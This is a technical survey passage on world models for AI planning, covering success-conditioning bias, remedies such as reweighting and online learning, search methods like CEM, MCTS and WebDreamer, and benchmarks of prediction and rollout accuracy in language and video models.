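*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling game to show how an agent can choose badly by imitating episodes that reached its goal. One action always earns 1 point. Another earns 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the data contains both equally often, a third of the episodes that earned 1 point came from the gamble. A model conditioned on earning 1 point therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged.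 Their remedy, ESPER, groups episodes by features that carry no information about luck, and labels each episode with its group's average return. In Connect Four, against an opponent who plays partly at random, this raised the best score from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1.

A more favourable result comes from *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which proves that exactly imitating the actions in successful episodes can't make a policy worse than the one that produced the data. The gambling game is consistent with this, since −0.17 is much worse than a certain 1 but better than the average of the recorded play. Russo also warns that counting every return above some threshold as a success can pull the policy away from the true objective. The guarantee is of limited use to a planner because it covers the policy, not the forecast. Choosing the bus may be reasonable even though it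 is wrong to predict that the bus always comes. Discarding failed episodes before training, as Xiao and colleagues did for part of WebWorld's data, biases forecasts in the same way.

Conditioning on success can also make an agent too cautious. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe a mountain race with two trails. A runner on the ridge trail always wins if they take the correct fork later, while a runner on the forest trail wins three times in four whichever fork they take. If the recorded runners chose forks at random, only half of those on the ridge won, so a model conditioned on winning favors the forest, even though it would take the correct fork on the ridge. A planner that uses a language model to predict how a task will turn out after the first step risks the same mistake, because the prediction is based on a typical person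 from the data handling the remaining steps.

### Tests on language and video models

In the clearest test on language models, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised November 2025), Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 different prices. They asked about 1,000 people the same questions. The people bought less as prices rose, but the simulated customers bought most at middling prices. Gui and Toubia also had the model fill in details that a shop's price experiment would leave unchanged, such as what the customer paid last time, and its answers rose with the price in the prompt. The model had predicted what customers do in shops where the price happens to be high, but the researchers wanted to know what customers do when a shop raises the price.

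Telling the model that the price was drawn at random reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The wording of a prompt can therefore bring a language model closer to the interventional answer, which could not be worked out from the records alone. But for GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying only fell from 0.53 to 0.40, while training on the human survey brought it down to 0.11.

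Robot models often fail because their data contains too few alternative actions. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot demonstrations, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and ran the altered actions in a simulator to see which ones failed. On one set of tasks, a released model gave the failing sequences an average value of 0.601 and the successful ones 0.603. It overvalued the failures mainly because it barely responded to the action. Xu and colleagues prove that if the data contains only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the recorded outcomes as well as one that uses it. They add that this doesn't show a trained network will ignore the action.

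*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this shortcut in several kinds of model. In one task, an expert pushes a block, so whenever the pusher is far from the block, the recorded action moves it closer. Models trained on these recordings responded less to changes in the action when the expert's behaviour was one-sided. The paper also tested models on new goals that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. In tasks that involved touching objects, prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even for models that received the objects' exact positions instead of images. Errors grew much less for movement through free space.

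General video generators have similar difficulties. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that fails to lift a milk carton in a recording but lifts it cleanly in the generated video. *What-If World* (2026) tested nine leading video models on 319 pairs of scenes that differ in one physical variable. The best model scored 51.7% on the paired measure. Both videos in a pair can look convincing even when the difference between them is wrong.

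### What the remedies need

The most direct remedy is to record what the actor knew. If the refund records showed whether each claim was valid, a model could learn the two success rates, 95% and 5%, and average them over all customers to get 32%. A noisy stand-in for the hidden fact can also help, and using one raised rewards by about 65% in the test environments of *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Adding such facts to a prompt is less reliable. As Gui and Toubia gave simulated shoppers more personal traits, from 14 to 30, the error first fell and then rose. They suspect that the model gave too much weight to whatever was in the prompt.

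Reweighting makes recorded data resemble a trial in which everyone took the action. It weights each request by the inverse of the probability that the person would ask. A valid request counts 1/0.9 times and an invalid one 1/0.05 = 20 times, which again gives 32%. Engineers need those probabilities to compute the weights, and here the probabilities depend on the missing fact, so engineers must still know or assume something about it. Large weights also make the estimate unstable, since the 32% relies heavily on 350 invalid requests. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) develops reweighting and resampling methods for such data. By contrast, *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which proposes CURE, assumes that the conditional and interventional probabilities agree.

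The agent can learn an action's effect by trying it, without knowing the hidden facts. If it requested refunds for about 330 randomly chosen customers, it would know the success rate to within roughly five percentage points. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that when an agent learns from its own actions, ordinary conditional probabilities are already causal, because nothing unobserved influences both its choices and its rewards. In practice, the log must therefore include everything the agent used to choose its actions. The agent must also be able to tolerate failures, which is why robot researchers often use simulators.

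Trials are most informative when they change the action and little else. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the altered demonstrations, both failed and successful, and the share of failing actions that it rated as likely successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%. An equal number of failures from the robot's ordinary attempts helped much less. However, in the main run, false alarms on successful actions rose from 31% to 38%, and choosing the best of several proposed actions brought no clear benefit. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trains a model directly on the difference between two videos that start from the same view but follow different actions. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) also hold chance events fixed, so that their model predicts how a recorded episode would have changed under another action. This separates the action's effect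 from luck, but it requires paired runs with the same random events or a model that can infer those events from the recording.

The last remedy is to train the model on its own interactions. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock whose code sets 15 switches. Ten of the settings never change, and only the expert players know the other five. A model trained on expert games wrongly predicted that the lock would open after it flipped the switches. After training on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, its score on a measure of this delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16% to 17%, so the training mostly corrected its predictions of success. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies a similar idea to language agents, which try alternatives to an expert's action and learn from the states that follow.

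The feedback has to come from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained only on text it has generated will confirm its own delusions. They describe a method in which an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done after each of the agent's choices. Recorded demonstrations can't replace that expert, because they don't show how the expert would have continued after a choice different from the recorded one.

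If an agent has a separate planner, engineers can retrain only the transition model, which corrects its predictions and leaves the goal where people can inspect it. Retraining a model that also chooses the actions makes it better at pursuing the goal. Douglas and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, repeated rounds of this retraining lead to an optimal policy. They suggest that developers might deliberately leave some of the errors it would remove, to limit what a powerful model can do. That limit would be hard to preserve, since developers already train assistants on the assistants' own outputs.

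## Searching over imagined outcomes

A transition model predicts the result of one action in one state. The planner has to choose which states and actions to try, because there are usually far more possible futures than it can predict. The search methods it can use depend mainly on how much compute each prediction takes and on whether the actions are discrete, such as clicking links on a page, or continuous, such as setting the speed of a robot's arm.

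### Scoring a few proposed actions

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a planner for agents that use websites. On each page, a language model proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or typing a search, and then removes the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change. GPT-4o scores the predicted result 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong, and WebDreamer averages several of these scores. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again, which makes WebDreamer a form of MPC with very few candidates.

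WebDreamer can also look further ahead. The language model imagines a next action on the predicted page, then predicts its result. But in tests on real websites, looking one step ahead worked better than two or three. Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the imagined actions. The model tends to propose whatever would finish the task, even if the predicted page has no button for it. Every simulated future then scores fairly well, so the scores no longer separate good first actions from bad ones. Prediction errors also build up over longer rollouts.

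### Sampling and refining whole plans

A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a planner can't list every action. Many robot planners instead sample plans and improve them with the cross-entropy method (CEM). The planner draws a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates each one in the world model and scores the results. It then refits the distribution to the mean and spread of the best few, so the next batch falls closer to the plans that scored well. After a few rounds, the robot starts on the resulting plan, and under MPC it repeats the search after each new observation.

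If the world model predicts features, the score is often the distance to a picture of the goal. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, use the cost

$$C(a_1,\dots,a_H)=\big\|\hat z_H-E(o_{\text{goal}})\big\|^2$$

where $\hat z_H$ stands for the features predicted after the last action and $E(o_{\text{goal}})$ for the encoder's features of the goal picture.

CEM needs only predictions from the world model, but it needs many of them. A modest search with 100 sequences of five steps and three rounds uses 1,500 predictions per decision. The language model that planned the software project in an earlier experiment took about three seconds per prediction. At that speed, making 1,500 predictions one after another would take 75 minutes.

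### Growing a tree of futures

Monte Carlo tree search suits separate choices that build on one another. Each iteration has four phases. The search follows promising branches down the existing tree (selection), adds new actions and their predicted states at the end (expansion), plays on from there using a simple rule (simulation), and updates the scores of all the actions along the path (back-propagation). During selection, it picks the action

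$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\,\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ there. The square root is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, and $w$ sets how much weight it gets.

The trip to the station shows why the formula includes a bonus for neglected actions. Divide the points by ten, so that walking all the way is worth 0.8, and let $w=1$. The first iteration tries walking and scores 0.8. The second goes to the bus stop, where the model predicts that no bus is coming. The simple rule is to wait anyway, so the person misses the train and scores 0. The next five iterations all choose walking. By then walking has six visits and the stop has one, which gives

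$$\text{walk: } 0.8+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 7}{6}}=1.37\qquad\text{stop: } 0+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 7}{1}}=1.39$$

The eighth iteration therefore returns to the stop. Suppose the model predicts a bus this time, and the person rides it and scores 1. This raises the stop's average to 0.5 and its total to 1.52, compared with 1.39 for walking. The ninth iteration therefore goes to the stop again. This time the model predicts no bus, and the search tries walking on from there, which scores 0.8. As the search settles on riding when a bus is coming and walking on when it isn't, the stop's average rises towards 0.95, the value of the best plan. A planner that ruled out the stop after one bad result would have ended up with a plan worth only 0.8.

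In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) applied this search to a language model that both suggests actions and predicts their results. They tested the method, RAP, on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging up to five blocks into given stacks. A move scores well if the language model gives it a high probability and if the predicted state meets more of the goal's conditions. When LLaMA-33B wrote out a plan directly, it solved 2% of the four-move problems and none of the six-move ones. With 20 iterations of RAP, it solved 88% and 42%. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because generating ten plans per problem and counting it as solved if any plan was correct gave only 7% and 0%. But RAP also had a list of legal moves based on the puzzle's rules, and its score checked each predicted state against the goal. The plain language model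 had neither, so some of the improvement may come from these additions.

RAP often returns the single path with the highest reward it found. This works in Blocksworld, where each move has only one possible result. In the station example, it could select a rollout in which waiting worked because the bus happened to come, which is the same mistake as conditioning on success.

### Following the gradient

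If the world model is a neural network and the actions are continuous, a planner can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the predicted final state. It can then adjust the whole plan to bring that state closer to the goal. But the calculation becomes unstable over a long rollout because it passes through the network many times. The planner can also get stuck when the route must first lead away from the goal, for example around a wall.

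GRASP, a planner from Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, begins with a rough guess at every intermediate state. It adjusts these states along with the actions, so the world model can check all the steps at the same time instead of one after another. GRASP minimises

$$\sum_{t}\big\|F(\bar s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\|^2+\gamma\sum_{t}\big\|F(\bar s_t,a_t)-g\big\|^2$$

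where $F$ is the world model, $g$ is the goal and $\gamma$ is a weight. The left-hand sum is large when the guessed states don't follow from one another, and the right-hand sum pulls each predicted state towards the goal. GRASP also adds random noise to the states to help the plan escape dead ends. From time to time, it rolls the plan out in order from the true starting state and corrects the actions. Without this correction, success on one task fell from 59.0% to 1.6%.

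The bar over $s_t$ means GRASP treats the model's input state as fixed when it calculates the adjustments. Otherwise, the planner can find a tiny, meaningless change to a distant state that makes the model predict arrival at the goal in a single step, which is a case of model exploitation.

GRASP's benefits appear on long plans. On Push-T, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, GRASP succeeded about as often as CEM at a horizon of 40 steps (59.0% and 61.4%) but typically took 8.5 seconds instead of 35.3. At 50 steps, it succeeded in 43.4% of trials, compared with 30.2% for CEM. Its success rate was only 10.4% at 80 steps, and at 30 steps or fewer CEM did about as well or better. Psenka and colleagues measured success inside the learned world model, so their results show how well the planners search, but not whether the plans would work in the real environment.

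### Training a policy inside the model

WebDreamer, CEM, RAP and GRASP search again for each new problem, whereas Dreamer trains its policy beforehand on imagined sequences. The estimated value of each sequence's final state accounts for the rewards that would come later. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a higher predicted total reward than expected.

Training a policy in the world model is worthwhile when an agent will face the same kind of task many times or must react too quickly to search. It also makes a slow world model more practical, because the simulation happens before the agent has to act. However, a new goal usually requires more training.

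### What each planner can afford

LaLa-World allows a direct comparison of CEM and a language model as planners. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, it predicts features, but it takes its actions in words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so a language model can propose a handful of plans. LaLa-World rolls them out and returns only the cost of each, which the language model uses to revise its proposals. After one to three rounds, the system carries out the plan with the lowest cost. The table gives success rates in percent, with the number of rollouts per episode in brackets. For DROID, a set of recordings from real robots, the figure is a score for how well the chosen actions match the recorded ones.

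| Planner | Wall (navigation) | PointMaze (navigation) | RoboCasa (reaching) | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 95.8 (9,000) | 56.2 (9,000) | 40.6 (54,000) | 40.2 (4,500) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 (90) | 31.2 (90) | 53.1 (80) | 36.2 (40) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3 (8) | 26.1 (24) | 17.4 (96) | 44.7 (48) |

The language models needed only 8 to 96 rollouts, compared with 4,500 to 54,000 for CEM, which starts from random actions. Their results were mixed, and both did much worse than CEM in PointMaze, where the planner has to choose precise forces to push a ball. The rollout counts also leave out the computation for running the language model, so fewer rollouts don't necessarily mean less computation per decision.

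The saving matters most when each prediction takes a lot of computation, as with a video-style generator that removes noise over several passes. Song and colleagues trained such a generator, similar in size to LaLa-World and on the same data. With five passes per prediction, it took 13.9 times as long to plan as LaLa-World and scored lower on average (48.0 against 59.4). They estimated that testing it with 50 passes would take about 25 days on eight H100 processors.

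The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a reasonable choice for a small feature predictor, and gradient-based planning can save time on longer plans if the network is differentiable. A code world model that runs thousands of steps a second can support a large tree search, although a planner usually can't take gradients through it. With a prompted language model, the compute budget is often enough only to score a few actions or grow a small tree.

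### When the target lies beyond the rollout

A short rollout is cheaper, but it may end long before the task does. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far away a goal can be before the planner's scores stop being useful. They trained small predictors on five frozen image and video encoders, and tested them mainly on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and pushing objects. The rollout length $K$ is the number of steps the model imagines, while the target distance $L$ is how many steps ahead the target lies in an expert's demonstration. The score is the smallest distance between the target and any state in the rollout:

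$$J_L(a)=\min_{1\le k\le K}\big[1-\cos(\hat z_{t+k}(a),\,z_{t+L})\big]$$

Here $\cos$ measures how similar the predicted features $\hat z_{t+k}$ are to the target's features $z_{t+L}$. At points along each demonstration, the researchers compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. They counted a target as within range if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's actions.

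With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, while the tasks took the expert 16 to 53. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend the range, whereas using longer rollouts did. For a target 20 steps away, an average of 33% of random action sequences scored better than the expert's with a five-step rollout, and none did with a 20-step rollout. In the drawer-closing task, most of the random sequences scored better than the expert's with the five-step rollout.

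To find out whether prediction errors were responsible, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly. With a five-step rollout, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to 20 steps away. The learned model reached 40% at the longer distance. On a group of eight tasks, with a five-step rollout and a target 20 steps away, the learned model outperformed the simulator by 17% to 4%. When the rollout was long enough to reach the target, the simulator led by 55% to 37%. The two planners measured distance differently, so these comparisons are not exact, but accurate predictions clearly weren't enough when the rollout stopped short of the target.

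The cause is the planner's score, which rewards states that look closer to the target. A good plan may need a detour, such as moving the gripper away from the goal position to pick up an object. If the rollout ends during the detour, the planner can reject a good plan even with a better world model. The planner needs a longer rollout, a nearer target or a score that counts the detour as progress. WebDreamer takes the last option by asking a language model whether a page is "on track", but the score then depends on that model's judgement.

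The researchers also let the planner control the simulated robot through whole tasks, with 20 episodes for each of 16 tasks.

| Planning set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollout, no new observations after the start | 23% |
| Five-step rollout, new observation after every step (MPC) | 30% |
| 30-step rollout with MPC, same amount of computation | 47% |
| Five-step rollout with MPC, targets five steps ahead | 76% |

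New observations corrected the planner's estimate of the current state, but it still compared a short rollout with a distant goal. The 30-step planner did better even though it evaluated only 17 candidates at a time instead of 100. With six times the computation, it reached 52%. The 76% result relied on nearby targets taken from an expert's run of the same episode, so it is not yet practical. Finding such targets without an expert remains an open problem.

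A world model can also choose among actions that a trained policy proposes. In the same study, the robot policy π0 succeeded in 65% of episodes on its own. When it proposed eight action sequences at each step and the world model picked one, success rose to 77% and did not fall on any task. This set-up again used targets from expert demonstrations, which the policy did not have on its own. But the targets alone don't explain the gain, since an untrained predictor with the same targets did worse than the policy without a predictor. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero, because the world model can't select a good action if the policy never proposes one.

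### When simulation beats acting without it

In WebDreamer, simulating the results of actions clearly helped when a good language model made the predictions. With GPT-4o, the success rate on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, was 23.6%, compared with 17.6% for an agent that acted without simulating. Simulation also raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on live websites, and from 20.2% to 25.0%, or five more tasks, on another set of 104. In a further test, asking the language model to rank actions without imagining their results brought only a small improvement.

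The gain depended on how good the predictions were. When a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, replaced GPT-4o in predicting the pages, the gain disappeared on two of the three sets. After Gu and colleagues trained that model on 3.1 million examples of page changes, it came close to GPT-4o on all three.

An agent can also explore by actually clicking through pages and backing up when a path fails. This method solved 26.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer. On the shopping site, it took 786 seconds per task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the agent that acted directly. The method also relied on resetting the site, which an agent can't do after placing an order at a real shop. Simulation is therefore most useful when the agent can't undo a mistake.

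An accurate world model may not help an agent that has to decide for itself when and how to use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models, including GPT-5, on four kinds of task in games, navigation and robot control. The agents could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before acting. With the copy available, average success fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-5, which used the copy in only 21% of tasks, improved from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all tasks and dropped from 35% to 27%. Requiring the agents to simulate before each action lowered average success on every kind of task.

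Since the copy was exact, wrong predictions can't explain these losses. The agents often repeated actions, kept replanning or misread the simulation's results. Qian and colleagues also found that agents tended to simulate a single idea to confirm it, and they suggest simulating several and comparing the results. WebDreamer and CEM do this automatically. Agents that made more simulation calls succeeded less often, but that may partly be because harder tasks prompted more calls. Simulated steps also counted towards the same limit as real ones, so some agents may have run out of turns.

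Training can teach a model when to plan. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, and to write any plan as a series of actions and predicted states. Their 30-billion-parameter model used 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than competing agents of similar size on mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. Reinforcement learning made its plans 22.8% longer on average, but increased the share of turns with planning by only 2 percentage points. The plans are readable, but the same network proposes the actions and predicts their results, so engineers can't replace the world model and keep the same planner, as they can with CEM.

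## Testing predictions over one step and over many

The most direct way to judge a world model is to let an agent plan with it and count how often the plans succeed. That takes a lot of work, so researchers often use simpler tests, such as comparing one predicted state with the real one, running the model for many steps, or checking whether its videos obey the laws of physics. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

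### Predicting the next state

The first results for language models were discouraging. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 small text games about science and everyday tasks. GPT-4 received a list of every object and its properties, usually along with the rules, and had to write the state that would follow an action. When the action changed something, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. It did better on the direct effect of an action, such as turning on a tap (77.1% at best), than on what the environment did by itself afterward, such as filling the cup in the sink (49.7%). A planner needs the second kind of prediction to evaluate waiting or an action with a delayed effect. Many of the errors involved arithmetic or scientific knowledge. Four of the researchers did the task on a sample from GPT-4's five worst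 games and scored 80%, compared with about 50% for GPT-4.

Counting exact matches works well in games like these, where each action has one correct result, but it can mislead when chance is involved. In the station example, the bus comes on three mornings in four. A model that has exactly the right probabilities and samples one outcome from them each morning would match the real outcome only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

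Sometimes a model's input lacks the information needed to predict what happens next. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) uses pairs of computer screens that look alike but differ in facts not shown, such as what the user last copied. Two models given only the screen never made correct predictions for both members of a pair. When a separate program supplied an estimate of the hidden facts, they got about 80% of the pairs right.

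A shorter prediction can be more useful than a more complete one. The model in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes the next web page in about 92 tokens, while WebWorld uses about 413 to write out the whole page. The short descriptions were easier to match to the real result (80.8% against 70.2%), but the model had been trained on a similar task. The descriptions also helped another model pick the best of several actions more often (72.7% against 67.6%), which is better evidence of their value for planning.

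### Letting the model run

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested single predictions and whole rollouts in the same environments. They fine-tuned small language models on 40,000 to 70,000 episodes of GPT-4o acting in each of four environments, including failed episodes. A fifth environment, a collection of software tools, had 160,000 single-step examples. To test rollouts, they let an agent work through a task entirely inside the world model, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment from the start. The table gives the average ratio over seven agents.

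| Environment | Exact next states, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact next states, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | single step only |

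The fine-tuned model predicted the next state exactly more often in WebShop than in TextWorld, but its WebShop rollouts were much less reliable. In TextWorld, many different wordings can describe the same state, so an inexact prediction often didn't harm the plan. In WebShop, the model had to make up the results of each product search. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

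A high average can also hide false predictions of success. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, every TextWorld task succeeded inside the fine-tuned model, but the same actions succeeded only 69% of the time in the real game. The agent succeeded 97% of the time when it played the real game directly, so it did worse by planning inside the model.

Li and colleagues attribute the low ratios of weaker agents to training data that came only from GPT-4o, which rarely made the odd moves those agents make. To test this in SciWorld, they trained one model on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. With the mixed data, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, even though it was not one of the four. Those ratios are based on replay success rates of only 6% and 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, although the mixture included its episodes.

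Accuracy kept improving with more data for longer in the open-ended environments than in those with fixed rules. It levelled off at about 20,000 episodes in the three fixed-rule environments and at about 70,000 in WebShop, and was still rising at 160,000 examples on the software tools. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough to learn most of the fixed rules.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, looked for the point where rollouts go wrong. They wrote a correct plan for each of 31 text environments, ran the first part in the real game, and had GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini predict the rest. The model had to correctly predict the final score, whether the game was over, and whether the player had won. Accuracy fell as the model simulated more of the plan, from the last quarter to all of it. But long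 tasks were not always harder than short ones, and the subject knowledge a task required affected its difficulty more than its length did. In a related test, where the models had to propose actions, a few key steps caused much of the difficulty.

Every plan in the rollout test was correct, so the results show how often the models reject a good plan but not how often they accept a bad one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is serious for planning because a planner searches for plans that the model rates highly. They also point out that better predictions don't always lead to better choices. Suppose two actions are worth 80 and 100 points. A model that predicts 95 and 90 is much more accurate than one that predicts 150 and 200, but only the second model ranks the better action higher.

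### Physical laws in generated video

Two videos of the same event can differ in their pixels, so video models need a test that doesn't rely on matching them. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on up to 3 million clips of simple simulated shapes moving and colliding in two dimensions. Because the clips were simulated, they could compare a ball's speed in a generated video with its true speed. For a ball rolling at a constant speed, the average error was 0.012 when its size and speed were within the range of the training data, close to the 0.010 error from the measuring method itself. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reduced it.

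Training on ten times as much data did help with new combinations of familiar objects, reducing the share of videos that looked physically impossible from 67% to 10%. But Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were copying the most similar training example and had not learned a general law. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model could make a slow ball turn around for no reason. These models were small and had seen only simple shapes, so a generator pretrained on internet video may do better. The result still matters for planning, because a planner may consider actions that take objects outside the range of the training data.

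Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), uses footage of 66 real experiments, such as a tennis ball rolling into a rubber duck. A model receives the start of each scene and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real recording in where, when and how strongly things move. Each experiment has two real takes, and a score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is. In the original tests, how realistic a video looked was largely unrelated to its physical accuracy.

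*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of the 198 prompts were unclear and 59 of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After both problems were corrected, the six models tested scored between 25 and 35. The highest-scoring model, Grok Imagine Video, scored 53 for where movement occurred but only 21 for where and when combined. An agent that has to catch or avoid something needs to predict both.

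Scores for a commercial model can also change after its release. With the same prompts, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 and averaged 15.7 in April 2026. Anyone who plans with a model hosted on a company's servers would need to repeat the tests regularly.

Physics-IQ takes points off for an outcome that differs from the real one even if it is physically possible, so a low score doesn't prove that a video breaks the laws of physics. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks for violations directly by marking each video pass or fail on five rules, such as that solid objects don't pass through each other. A video can pass all five and still show the wrong outcome, such as a cup landing on a shelf when it would really have fallen. Physics-IQ tests predictions of how a scene continues by itself, not how it would change if an agent did something different.

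### Success when an agent carries out the plan

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video models improve an agent's decisions. A vision-language model proposes several plans, a video model generates a video of what the agent would see under each, and the agent carries out the plan whose video scores best. It then looks at the real scene and plans again. For each task, the table compares the agent without a video model to the same agent with the best video model tested.

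| Task in a simulated environment | Without a video model | With the best video model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a photo | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The gains shown are for the best of many video models, so they look somewhat larger than a typical model would bring. For the robot arm, a difference of two percentage points is four of the 200 episodes, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. However, when a weaker policy proposed the robot's movements, adding a video model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the benefit also depends on how good the agent is without one.

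The models that made the most attractive videos were often not the most useful. Success was more closely related to what Zhang and colleagues call controllability, which they measured by comparing the predicted view with the real view after the same action. Consistent with this, further training on recorded actions and views raised the success rate with the video model Wan2.1 from 38.2% to 45.1% on the photo task, and helped more than switching to a newer generator. *WorldArena* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent commercial models. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest scores for visual quality but did not stand out on measures that matter for robots.

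A world model can also predict how well a robot's policy would perform, which saves time on the real robot. *ProWorld* (2026) compares success rates in generated video with real ones for 12 combinations of policy and task, and finds a correlation of 0.95, against 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models. The estimates are better for ranking policies than for judging whether a policy is good enough to use. On the fitted trend, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time on the real robot succeeds about 19% of the time in the model. The 19% estimate was 26% when the training data had no failed attempts. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes a stricter test called RoboWM-Bench, which extracts the actions from a generated video and checks whether they work when carried out.

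Li and colleagues tested whether a world model's predictions help an agent in WebShop, where paying ends the task and can't be undone. Before paying, the agent used the world model to predict whether the purchase would meet the customer's request, and kept shopping if not. With up to ten checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. All seven agents improved, but more checks were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50. The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and behaviour, which makes the predictions less reliable.

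World models also helped train agents. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful episodes from the world model did as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones. In the published version of the study, Li and colleagues (2026) report a 15% gain in SciWorld from teaching an agent to predict its environment before reinforcement learning.

### How errors accumulate

The simplest calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability $p$, a rollout of $H$ steps contains no errors with probability $p^H$. At 98% accuracy, about 55% of 30-step rollouts would be error-free ($0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$). At the 59.9% accuracy that GPT-4 reached in the text games, fewer than 1% of ten-step rollouts would be error-free.

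Prediction errors at different steps can be nearly independent. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026), a model predicted 98.1% of observations exactly. If its errors were independent, 85.7% of its eight-step rollouts would have no errors, and the measured share was 86.9%. The small difference suggests the errors were slightly clustered within rollouts.

Some errors hardly matter to a planner, which needs to know how far off the predicted total reward could be. Suppose the same plan runs in the model and in reality, the reward at each step lies between 0 and $R$, and the planner knows the reward function. Let $e$ be the largest total variation distance, at any step, between the predicted and real distributions over next states. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

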